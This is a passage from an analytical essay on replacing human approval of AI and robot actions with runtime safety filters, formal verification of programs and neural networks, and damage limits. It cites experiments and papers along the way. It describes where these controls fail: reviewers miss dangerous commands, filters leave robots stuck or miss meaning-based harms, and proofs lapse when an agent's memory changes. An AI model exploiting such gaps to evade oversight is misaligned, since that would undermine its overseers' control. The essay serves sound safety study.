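The reply also depends on people reviewing better when they have less to review. Anthropic's experiment supports this only in part. Testers did about three times better early in a session than after 50 prompts, but they still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fewer prompts are unlikely to be enough unless each one also shows the reviewer what is at stake. Human reviewers could use the same facts that Anthropic now gives its classifier, which include whether a code upload is going to a public or private repository, and the repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work.

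Some developers already reserve their attention this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but returns to manual approval for work that touches other teams. He is one satisfied customer, so his habits are weak evidence of what most developers do.

### What would count against this view

A good counterexample to the view would be a valuable task that no redesign could make interceptable without destroying its purpose. A system that merely lacks a checkpoint today doesn't count, because on this view its builders should have included one. The more tasks there are that cannot be made interceptable, the weaker the claim that interceptability is a design choice. Defenders could still say that nobody should automate those tasks, but they would then have to justify giving up the benefits.

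The case for human approval would be weak if experienced staff, responsible for their own systems and shown only a few well-explained requests a day, still approved most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's testers did not have that responsibility and saw more requests. Evidence that staff approve dangerous requests would not undermine automatic checkpoints, but the case for those would fail if organisations that adopted strict ones regularly ended up with broader permissions than organisations that started with looser rules. The growth in allow-rules is an early sign of pressure towards broader permissions, although it came from a system that asked about nearly every command, which defenders of this view do not now recommend.

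## The view that a fast automatic filter can replace approval

A robot may receive fifty motor commands a second, too many for a person to approve one at a time. Many control engineers think individual approval is unnecessary, because people can set limits in advance, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle, and a safety filter can enforce them at every step. A safety filter is an automatic component that changes a controller's command just enough to keep the machine inside a defined safe set. Like the sandbox described earlier, it lets people approve a region and leave the system free inside it, but it replaces an action that would cross the boundary with one that stays inside, where a sandbox would refuse the action. The theory comes from work on machines that move, though automatic checks on trading orders apply a related idea to software.

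*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, judged the danger correctly but could only radio the unconscious student to recover, and did so three times. At about the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

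In the terms of the enforcement theorems, the automatic system had to insert actions as well as suppress them, because blocking the pilot's commands alone would not have ended the dive.

### An unverified controller and a verified fallback

Hobbs and colleagues call this approach runtime assurance. One common version, the Simplex architecture, has two controllers and a switching rule. The primary controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. It might be a neural network, or a person. The backup controller may do nothing more than brake, but engineers can prove that it keeps the machine safe. At each step, the filter predicts the state the machine would reach under the primary controller's command. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*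 (2022) gives the rule as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

u_act = u_des if φ(x, u_des) ∈ C, otherwise u_b

Here x is the machine's current state, u_des is the primary controller's proposed command, u_b is the backup's command, and u_act is the command that reaches the motors. φ(x, u_des) is the predicted next state, and C is the safe set.

The safe set must exclude states where a crash has become unavoidable, as well as crashes themselves. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. A state belongs in the safe set only if the controller can keep the machine out of trouble for as long as it runs. If the filter intervened only when the car was about to touch the wall, the backup would brake too late.

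Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a Simplex system can let the primary controller operate only within the certified region of its backup. If engineers can prove only that braking works below one metre per second, the filter must forbid higher speeds, even if the brakes would have worked. Jäger and colleagues loosen this limit by switching between several backups and calculating a safe region for the current context as the robot runs. In their tests, this kept the system safe when they injected faults, and it shielded a primary controller trained by imitation.

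Switching also takes time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a safe switch needs, including enough warning to cover delays in sensing and switching, and rules for handing control back. Without such rules, the machine can switch back and forth between its two controllers.

For AI systems, the main attraction is that nobody has to verify the model. Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying the safety mechanism does not become harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. A company could retrain its robot's neural network every week and keep the same proof. But Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, but does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

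The arrangement also assumes that the primary controller cannot interfere with the filter. *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* describes a robot computer whose safety functions can run on a physically isolated processor with its own power, clocks and connections. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the product into its system for detecting people. Because NVIDIA is describing its own product, its account is better evidence of what robot makers can buy than of how well it works.

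### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex filter replaces the whole command, even when a small correction would be enough. Control barrier functions allow smaller corrections. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) develops the method with cars in mind, and *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys the theory and its uses in robotics.

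The engineer first writes a function h that gives the machine's safety margin in each state x. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0, and the boundary is where h(x) = 0. The filter then requires every command to satisfy a condition on dh/dt, the rate at which the margin changes:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

The function α is increasing and equals zero at zero. The simplest choice is a constant gain times h. The margin may then shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and must not shrink at all at the boundary.

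Earlier conditions either took effect too late or were too strict. A theorem from the 1940s restricts the machine only once it has reached the boundary. Some later methods did not allow the margin to shrink anywhere, which would have stopped a robot from moving closer to a table to pick something up. In their central theorem, Ames and colleagues state that if h meets some technical requirements, any suitably smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the machine in the safe set. If sensor noise or a modelling error pushes the machine outside, h becomes negative, and the condition then requires the margin to grow until the machine is back inside.

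To choose a command, the filter solves a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program at every step:

minimise ½‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

The filter selects the command u closest to the desired one among those that meet the condition. If the desired command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. For the machines that Ames and colleagues consider, the condition is linear in u, so a computer can solve the problem quickly. With one condition and no limits on the motors, a direct formula gives the solution.

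Real motors have limits, so sometimes no available command meets the condition. *Physical AI* therefore requires a fallback for when the optimisation fails. It also requires up-to-date estimates of the machine's state.

### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose a wall stands at 1 m along a track and a robot is at x = 0.8 m. The controller sets the robot's velocity v, and the margin is the distance to the wall, h = 1 − x = 0.2 m. When the robot moves forward at v, the margin shrinks at the same rate, so dh/dt = −v. With a gain of 2 per second, the condition becomes:

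−v ≥ −2 × 0.2, so v ≤ 0.4 m/s

If the controller proposes 1.0 m/s, the filter cuts it to 0.4 m/s. It would have left a proposal of 0.3 m/s unchanged.

With a control period of 0.02 s, the robot moves 8 mm before the next command. It is now at 0.808 m with a margin of 0.192 m, so the filter lowers the cap to 0.384 m/s. In each period the robot covers at most 4% of the remaining distance. Even if the controller keeps proposing 1.0 m/s, the robot is still about 26 mm from the wall after one second, and in this model it never reaches the wall.

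Suppose the robot holds the first command for a full second, perhaps because the filter is slow. At 0.4 m/s it would travel 0.4 m and end up 0.2 m past the wall, so it hits the wall. The filter's answer was correct in both cases for the position it measured, but here the robot kept using that answer long after its position had changed. At this gain, the robot can hold a command for up to half a second without passing the wall, whatever distance it starts from. Delay can also make a machine unstable, which is a separate problem.

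Engineers can design for the longer interval by restricting the margin at the next step instead of its instantaneous rate of change:

h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(this step), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

The 20-millisecond case corresponds to γ = 0.04. Holding 0.4 m/s for a second would need γ = 2, which the rule doesn't allow. With one-second steps, the highest permitted speed at this distance is 0.2 m/s, which takes the robot exactly to the wall. A slow filter can therefore be safe if the robot also moves slowly.

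The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. At 0.4 m/s, the falling speed cap requires it to start slowing at 0.8 m/s². If its brakes can slow it at only 0.2 m/s², it needs 0.4 m to stop but has only 0.2 m. An engineer would then have to include the robot's speed in its state and subtract the stopping distance from h.

### Computing the states from which failure is unavoidable

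School physics is enough to calculate the stopping distance of a robot on a track. For a more complicated machine, engineers can use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from failure. In simplified form, a computer marks every state that counts as a failure. It then marks every state from which all available commands lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until no more states qualify. Failure is unavoidable from any marked state. Ramadge and Wonham's procedure for discarding histories has the same structure, but it works on sequences of events instead of physical states.

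Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give the calculation as an equation:

V(s) = min{ h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

Here h(s) is the margin in state s, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the machine will have from now on if it takes the best possible actions. If V(s) is negative, the machine will fail whatever it does. For the car two feet from the wall, h is positive but V is negative.

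A filter based on V can let the controller do almost anything while V is safely positive, and apply the safest action when V is close to zero. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) describes the method as unusually general, since it handles nonlinear machines, outside disturbances and sets of any shape. But the memory and time it requires grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) calls it practically intractable beyond about five.

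The state of a seven-joint arm has 14 variables if it includes the position and speed of each joint. With 100 grid points per variable, a computer needs ten billion cells for five variables and 10²⁸ for fourteen, so researchers train neural networks to approximate V. This makes the calculation feasible, but the filter was originally attractive because nobody had to verify a neural network, and it now contains one that can be wrong near the boundary.

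### Experiments on robot models

Several groups tested safety filters on VLAs in 2026. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on a real robot arm with two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and in every run an obstacle blocked the direct path. The filter used cameras to locate the obstacle, modeled it and the robot's hand as ellipsoids, and solved a quadratic program to keep them apart.

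The researchers first trained the models on ordinary demonstrations, in which nothing blocked the path. They also trained versions on two other sets of the same size but with more variety. In one set, the robot approached the goal along different curves with no obstacles, and in the other it went around obstacles. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot finished the task without a collision.

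| Training and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary demonstrations, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Paths around obstacles, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The filter alone prevented every collision, but the robot seldom finished the job. A VLA learns by imitating demonstrations, and ordinary demonstrations go straight to the goal. When the filter pushes the hand to one side, the cameras show a view that was rare in the training data, and the model's next command is unreliable. The filter corrects only dangerous commands, so useless ones can move the arm further from familiar positions, avoiding collisions but making no progress on the task. For π0.5, the share of drawers closed, with or without a collision, fell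 from 45% to 5% when the researchers turned on the filter.

Varied demonstrations exposed the model to more positions from which it could still finish the task, but they did not replace the filter. Without the filter, the retrained π0.5 models avoided collisions in 80% and 65% of runs on the sponge task, and in only 50% and 35% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

The headline improvement, from 0% to 90%, therefore involved both a filter and new training data. The 90% is also based on just 20 runs, 18 of them successful. The safety result is firmer, with no collisions in the 240 filtered runs summarised in the table, but those runs covered two tabletop tasks with a stationary obstacle.

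In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter against moving obstacles in simulation. A filter has to identify which objects the robot may touch, or the arm could never pick anything up. Earlier systems used a large vision-language model to identify the obstacles, but this was so slow that they did it only once, at the start. Park and colleagues found a faster signal in one attention head of the VLA π0.5. An attention head is a part of a neural network that determines how much each piece of the input influences the result, and this one reliably picked out the object the robot was about to approach. Their filter exempts that object and treats everything else as an obstacle. If the signal is unclear, it exempts nothing.

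With moving obstacles, the robot collided with something in an average of 76% of episodes without a filter and 71% with a filter that located the obstacles only at the start. The attention-guided filter reduced the average to 27% by updating the obstacles' positions at every step. When the obstacles stayed still, the simpler filter did slightly better, with collisions in 21% of episodes against 27% for the attention-guided filter, though the simpler filter had exact information from the simulator.

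The filter takes 49.3 ms per step on average, just under the robot's 50 ms control period, so some steps probably overrun. That average excludes the VLA's own computation, about 30 ms per step, which the researchers ran on a second graphics processor.

Many of the remaining collisions occur because the filter protects the robot's hand but not its elbow or upper arm, or because the cameras can misjudge an object's shape. Park and colleagues also simplified the barrier function, and they call the result a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate. The theorem about control barrier functions applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from it.

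A filter can also leave a robot safe but stuck. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes new resting points that a filter can create. At such a point, the filter keeps cancelling the controller's push towards its goal, so the robot stays where it is. Tabbara and colleagues saw something similar in simulation, where an arm jittered in front of an obstacle and made no progress.

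### Harms that depend on meaning

The main objection is that filters enforce rules about regions of states, while many harms depend on what an action means or why someone wants it. A robot might follow the same path whether it hands a bottle of pills to a patient or a toddler. A filter that receives only joint angles and distances must treat both cases the same way, as Alglave and Cousot's guard did with the two drafts.

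The objection applies to ordinary robots too. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters mostly cover hazards such as collisions and leaving the road. A vehicle can pass all these checks while following an instruction that makes it impossible to reach a required checkpoint or stay within its remaining budget.

Engineers can often address this by adding variables to the state. If one variable records what is in the bottle and another records who is reaching for it, "never hand medicine to a child" becomes a region of states the robot must stay out of. The monitor for the password file used the same method when it recorded whether the agent had read the file. But somebody has to think of the variable beforehand, and a sensor has to measure it fast enough. Intent is harder still, because the robot may be unable to measure anything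 that distinguishes someone who wants a knife for bread from someone who wants to hurt a person.

Actions by software agents are also harder to adjust. A filter can reduce a velocity from 1.0 to 0.4 m/s, but a command that deletes a database has no obvious, slightly safer version. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending filters to dialogue, using AI models' learned representations of the situation. In its hypothetical example, the filter changes an assistant's advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl, a small correction that requires knowing that some bowls are unsafe to microwave.

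*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies the idea to deployed systems for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming students in schools. One model proposes what to say, and an observer model checks it against written constraints and can have it changed. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that this provides no absolute formal guarantee, because the system is uncertain about the state of the conversation and social norms are hard to turn into rules it can check.

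### How far language-conditioned filters meet the objection

Tabbara and colleagues tested a more direct reply, a robot filter that takes its safety rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". A neural network uses the camera images and the sentence to estimate V for the proposed action. If the estimate is too low, the filter samples up to 200 alternatives and chooses the closest one that the network rates as safe. In principle, a user could change the rule without retraining the filter.

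The sentence affected what the robot did. In one simulated test, a controller steered the arm towards either an object named in the rule or one it left out. While grasping, the arm touched the named object in 26% of trials and the unnamed one in 74%. In a block-stacking task, the unfiltered controller always chose the wrong block first. With the filter working from camera images, the robot picked up the blocks in the right order in 80% of episodes with three blocks and 64% with four.

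The filter was much less reliable at preventing collisions. With camera images, it reduced the share of grasping episodes with a collision from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt the robot removed fell from 62% to about 6%. The filter also transferred only partly to objects that were not used in training. In the test with named objects, the arm touched the one it was supposed to avoid in 52% of grasping trials when the objects were new.

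The filter mode that was best at finishing tasks took about 220 ms per step to sample and rate the alternatives, more than four times the 50 ms control period. It could not have kept up on a real robot, but the simulator paused while it worked. A simpler mode, which uses the network's own safe action directly, took 43 ms. On camera images, the simpler mode had slightly fewer collisions in both tasks, so the slower mode was not clearly safer. However, the robot completed the three-block stack in only 33% of episodes with the simpler mode, compared with 52% with the slower one.

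The filter also accounts for less than its input suggests. During training, the researchers did not use a model to decide what counted as a violation. In the grasping and wiping tasks, they used the simulator's measurement of the distance between the robot and the named object. The sentence determines which object is measured, but the rule depends only on distance, not on whether the bottle is open or the milk is about to spill. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that their filter handles only the types of constraint it was trained on.

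They had considered using vision-language models to recognise failures directly, and tested eleven on 250 images of failures and 250 of safe scenes. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures and 95.2% of the safe scenes. Four models recognised fewer than 2% of the failures because they labelled nearly everything safe. Newer models may do better, but at 20 checks a second, even Gemini's false alarm rate of 4.8% would be a problem, since it amounts to about one false alarm every second. Successive images look alike, so the false alarms would probably come in runs, and the robot would stop less often but for longer.

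A model that judges meaning unreliably can still be useful if it can only add restrictions. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), a preprint from a robotics company, describes a system in which a learned model ranks several possible actions by their predicted risk and progress. A fixed shield, built from the robot's geometry and physical limits, removes any action that breaks its rules, and the learned model cannot override it. This limit matters because the full system's collision predictions still had a false-negative rate of 14% in simulation. The attention-guided filter lacks this protection because its learned signal decides which object to exempt, so if the signal picks the wrong object, the filter stops protecting it.

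When no action passes the shield, Zhong and colleagues' system tries to stop safely. If that fails, it backs up to a recent position, then searches for other actions, and finally asks a person to take over. Human approval is therefore still needed for cases the filter cannot settle, though an aircraft in a dive could not wait for it. Zhong and colleagues also want developers to report how often the system needs these fallbacks, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful. But their guarantee excludes hazards missing from the robot's model, such as an unexpected load or an object in a sensor's blind spot. A robot handing pills to a toddler could pass the shield because the movement itself is safe, and the system would then not ask a person to take over.

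## The view that the program or controller should be verified before it runs

Advocates of formal verification prefer to check a program or controller once, before it starts, rather than have a safety filter check every command while the machine runs. They try to prove mathematically that nothing the program or controller does can break a stated rule. If they succeed, nobody has to inspect the fifty commands a second that follow. The proof can take days because the machine is not yet running.

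A reviewer who reads a script instead of watching each step is already checking the program rather than its actions. A proof that the program follows a rule goes further, because it covers every input the rule mentions, including those the reviewer would never have thought of.

### A program that arrives with its own proof

In the 1990s, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University looked for a way to let an operating system run fast machine code from untrusted sources. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that whoever supplies the code should also supply a proof, and called the combination proof-carrying code. Necula sets out the procedure in *Proof-Carrying Code*.

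The receiver first publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations that foreign code may perform and the conditions for each. The producer compiles the program and constructs a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver then computes a logical formula from the code. The code obeys the policy if this formula is true, so a small program checks that the proof establishes the formula. Once the proof passes, the code can run any number of times without further checks.

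Because the receiver derives the formula from the code, a producer cannot substitute a proof about another program. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail. If it still succeeds, the altered code is safe too. The receiver has to trust its own checker and policy, but not the producer or the producer's compiler.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Necula's example is a hand-written machine-code function that adds up the numbers in a list. To prove that it never reads an invalid memory address, the producer needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true on every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that one register holds a valid list and another holds an integer. Finding the invariants for a large program can take a long time. The checker only has to confirm that each step of the proof follows a rule of logic. The checker can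 therefore be small enough for people to analyse completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

This makes the method attractive for software written by AI, since the receiver doesn't have to trust the author. The main obstacle has been the human effort that mechanised proofs require, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes as enormous. AI systems can now do some of this work. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark gives success rates for AI-written verified code in three programming languages, 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and expects them to rise soon. A low success rate wastes computing time but doesn't let bad code through, because the checker rejects the failures.

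However, the checker enforces only what the policy specifies. Necula's policy requires the function to use memory properly and return an integer, so a function that returned zero for every list would pass.

### From reviewed source to the running file

People usually review source code, but the machine runs a compiled file, and an error in the compiler can make that file behave differently from the source. A verified compiler comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code prescribes. The best-known example is CompCert, a compiler for C. Its developers proved this once, and the proof covers every valid program that CompCert compiles. Proof-carrying code needs a new proof for each program, but it works with any compiler.

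A receiver may also doubt that a file came from the reviewed source. Reproducible builds address this. Developers remove anything that makes two compilations differ, such as timestamps, so everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. If several people compile the source independently and get matching files, nobody can have tampered with just one of them. But if they all used the same faulty compiler, their files will match and contain the same fault.

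Neither technique reveals hidden behavior in a binary whose source code is missing. For a trained neural network, any proof has to be about the weights.

### Proving a property of a neural network

To verify a neural network, engineers specify a bounded set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. A solver then searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the set whose output lacks the property. The solver may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

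Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their solver on a network with one input, one output and two units between them. Each unit applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network can be written as:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the output y must never exceed 0.5. If x is positive, the second unit gives zero and y = x, so x = 0.8 is a counterexample. Now suppose the limit is 1. If x is positive, y still equals x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or negative, the first unit gives zero and y again equals x, so y is at most 0. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, which proves the property.

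Verifying a network is difficult because each unit can be active or inactive, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. Their solver delays the choice between active and inactive for as long as it can, and often never has to make it.

They tested the solver on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft and gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which certified aircraft hardware may not have the memory to hold. A set of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

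Katz and colleagues proved for all 42 networks they tested on this property that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving another property, about distant and much slower aircraft, took about 110 hours in total for 41 networks, and the solver timed out on the remaining four.

Counterexamples can reveal problems with the rule being checked as well as with the network. One rule required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The solver found violations in 35 networks, but the behavior turned out to be acceptable. The rule had not accounted for the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. Another counterexample confirmed a disagreement between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.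 Retraining changes the weights, so any proof about the old network must be redone.

These proofs concern the advice. They do not show that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision, a question Katz and colleagues leave for later work.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Verification tools have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 of them. Three settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. In the original experiments, some questions took days and others never finished.

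The largest network entered was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while many VLAs have billions. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 194 questions in a set with networks of up to 37 million parameters, and 3,164 of the 3,373 in the main track.

The gap is wider than it looks from parameter counts alone. The networks in the set with 37 million parameters have at most 308 inputs. On two image classifiers with under 4 million parameters but 3,072 inputs, the winner settled only 160 of 200 questions, although the team that supplied the questions had already removed the easiest. Those questions asked only whether tiny changes to an image could change its label. Another set contains vision transformers, which are closer in design to a VLA, but they have fewer than 80,000 parameters because the team that proposed them made them shallow and narrow to keep verification manageable.

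Some of the safety filters described earlier use a small neural network to estimate which states are safe. In one set of competition problems, tools must determine whether such a network is correct for every state in a bounded region, taking the machine's dynamics into account. Three tools settled all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. But the machines in these problems have between two and six state variables, while a seven-joint arm has fourteen.

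The verifiers themselves contain errors. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool that came fourth, and one from the winner. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a tool reports that a property holds, the competition does not require a proof that others can check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring one as a longer-term goal. Network verification therefore often lacks the checkable proofs that made proof-carrying code convincing. Researchers at Stony Brook University created the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track, but if it produced such proofs, users would not have to rely on that record.

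*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) also shows that a guarantee proved for a network need not hold when the network is deployed, because solvers usually assume exact arithmetic while real hardware rounds numbers.

### The limits of testing

When a system is too large to verify, engineers test it. As Vojdani (2026) tells his students in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, testing produces concrete examples of failure but cannot show that there are no bugs. It can, however, put a likely upper bound on how often failures occur.

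Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than about 3/n, n trials would all succeed less than 5% of the time. The robot arms with filters, for example, had no collisions in 240 runs, which at best supports a claim that fewer than 1.25% of such runs would end in a collision. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had failed, the bound would be one failure in 500,000 encounters.

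Aviation engineers commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. With testing alone, they would need about three billion hours without such a failure to support a claim that they had met this target. Ten thousand machines running continuously would take 34 years to log those hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a significant software update would restart the count.

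Even these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Engineers learn little more from running the same simulated encounter a thousand times than from running it once. A simulator can accumulate hours quickly, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated world. An average over ordinary use also gives no protection against someone who searches for the rare input that fails. A proof over a whole region of inputs avoids all these problems, provided the rule and the region are correctly chosen.

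### Learned components in aircraft

Aircraft makers need approval from certification authorities, so they have a practical reason to want such proofs. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed a test set of three networks to the competition. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and use sensor readings to estimate how much longer a component such as a bearing or pump will last. The company says assessing trained models is crucial to showing that they have no unintended functions. In 2023 it published a report on formal methods for learned components with EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency.

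The set tests three kinds of property. The estimate must not change much when a few readings are disturbed by 5% to 40%. It must move in a consistent direction when certain readings shift. For some ranges of readings, it must also fall within an expected range. Seven tools settled all 62 questions, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

This is good evidence that current tools can handle a realistic aviation component, though an authority would also have to accept the rules and the tools. The component is an unusually favourable case because it is small, it has a single narrow function, and engineers can express its requirements as ranges of numbers. A robot that takes instructions in English has none of these advantages.

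### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to extend the approach to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that a system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which needs three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the modelled world.

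Under the proposal, the world model can be incomplete as long as it covers every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. In the earlier example of the robot 0.2 m from a wall, the engineers might know only that the brakes slow it by somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8 m/s², depending on the floor. They can still prove safety for the weakest braking in that range. The robot must then approach at no more than about 0.28 m/s, although on the best floor it could stop in time from 0.57 m/s. The guarantee holds on any floor within the range, but not on a wet one where the brakes slow the robot by only 0.1 m/s².

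In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the real world accurately enough. He would rather put that effort into working out directly what could go wrong. For example, two tools in the competition settled all 80 questions about the stability of a drone controller, but the drone in those questions was a neural network trained to approximate how a simplified drone moves. The proofs therefore apply to a real drone only as far as the approximation does.

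In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal verification for decades. He is extremely sceptical that it will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names these two critiques as the most substantive. Defenders of the proposal point out that it does not require certainty or a formal proof, since a verifier that calculates a sound upper bound on the probability of harm would qualify. They also argue that engineers' limited use of formal methods in the past is weak evidence about the future, because AI systems are getting better at mathematics and may greatly reduce the work involved. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further, suggesting that agents could both learn world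 models that tools can analyse and measure how far these models are from reality.

Making proofs easier to produce would answer the objection about the effort they take, but not the one about the world model. A proof of a car's stopping distance still depends on measurements of its brakes, however quickly it is derived. This problem is more serious for some tasks than others. Engineers can measure brakes and add a safety margin, but the world model for an agent that sends emails would have to predict what the recipients do. A cautious model might have to allow for such a wide range of reactions that the verifier could approve almost nothing.

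Tegmark argues in *Provably Safe AI* that people could have a powerful network write an ordinary program, then verify and deploy that program instead of the network. This would avoid having to verify the large network itself. The approach suits tasks such as routing messages or checking payments, where programmers already know how to write the rules. It is less promising for a robot that has to recognise a cup on a cluttered table, since engineers turned to neural networks partly because they could not write such programs by hand.

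### Approval that lapses when the system changes

A proof can replace approving individual actions when engineers can state the harm precisely and the verified system doesn't change. The second condition is hard to meet for AI, since a company that retrains its robot every week would need new proofs every week. This is a reason to verify a small runtime filter instead.

It isn't obvious which parts of a language-model agent have to stay the same for its verification to remain valid. The weights may be fixed, but the agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, its tools and anything stored in its memory. An operator can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved file and refuse to load any other, but the fingerprint won't change when the agent saves a new note to memory.

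Proof-carrying code works better when programs change, because the receiver can check each new program as it arrives. If an agent writes a thousand-line script, the scaffold could refuse to run it until the agent supplies a proof that the script writes only to one directory and opens no network connections. A reviewer would no longer have to read the script to enforce those two rules, though the script could still corrupt every file in that directory.

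## The view that damage limits and recovery can replace prior approval

If a script corrupts every file in a directory, the damage depends largely on whether anyone can restore them. An owner with a snapshot from an hour ago loses an hour's work. Operations engineers, who keep websites and other online services running, work on this principle. They assume that some bad changes will get past any check, so they try to notice failures early, limit how far each one can spread, and restore what was there before. For AI agents, this means letting most actions run without approval, watching them with a short delay, and setting hard limits on the damage.

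### How much damage an agent can do before someone stops it

A simple relation gives the rough size of the loss:

loss ≈ r × h × (t_d + t_s) + I

Here r is the number of actions per second and h is the harm each one does. t_d is the time until someone notices, and t_s is the further time needed to stop the agent. I is any additional harm that nobody can undo, such as a leaked password.

Suppose an agent takes 10 actions a second and, once it goes wrong, each action does $500 of damage. If its operators stop it after ten minutes and none of the harm falls under I, the loss is 10 × 600 × $500 = $3 million. Capping the agent at one action a second reduces the loss to $300,000. Stopping it after one minute instead of ten has the same effect, and doing both reduces the loss to $30,000. But the rate cap makes the agent's useful work take ten times as long.

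A spending cap works even if nobody is watching. An agent that spends $5,000 a second will use up a $20,000 budget in four seconds. But the cap only limits harm from spending, so it won't stop an agent from deleting customer records.

In a staged release, engineers apply a change to a small share of users first. If the agent's actions reach 1% of customers and the harm shrinks in proportion, ten minutes of damage costs $30,000. But engineers may take longer to notice the problem because fewer customers will complain. If they take 50 minutes, the loss is $150,000.

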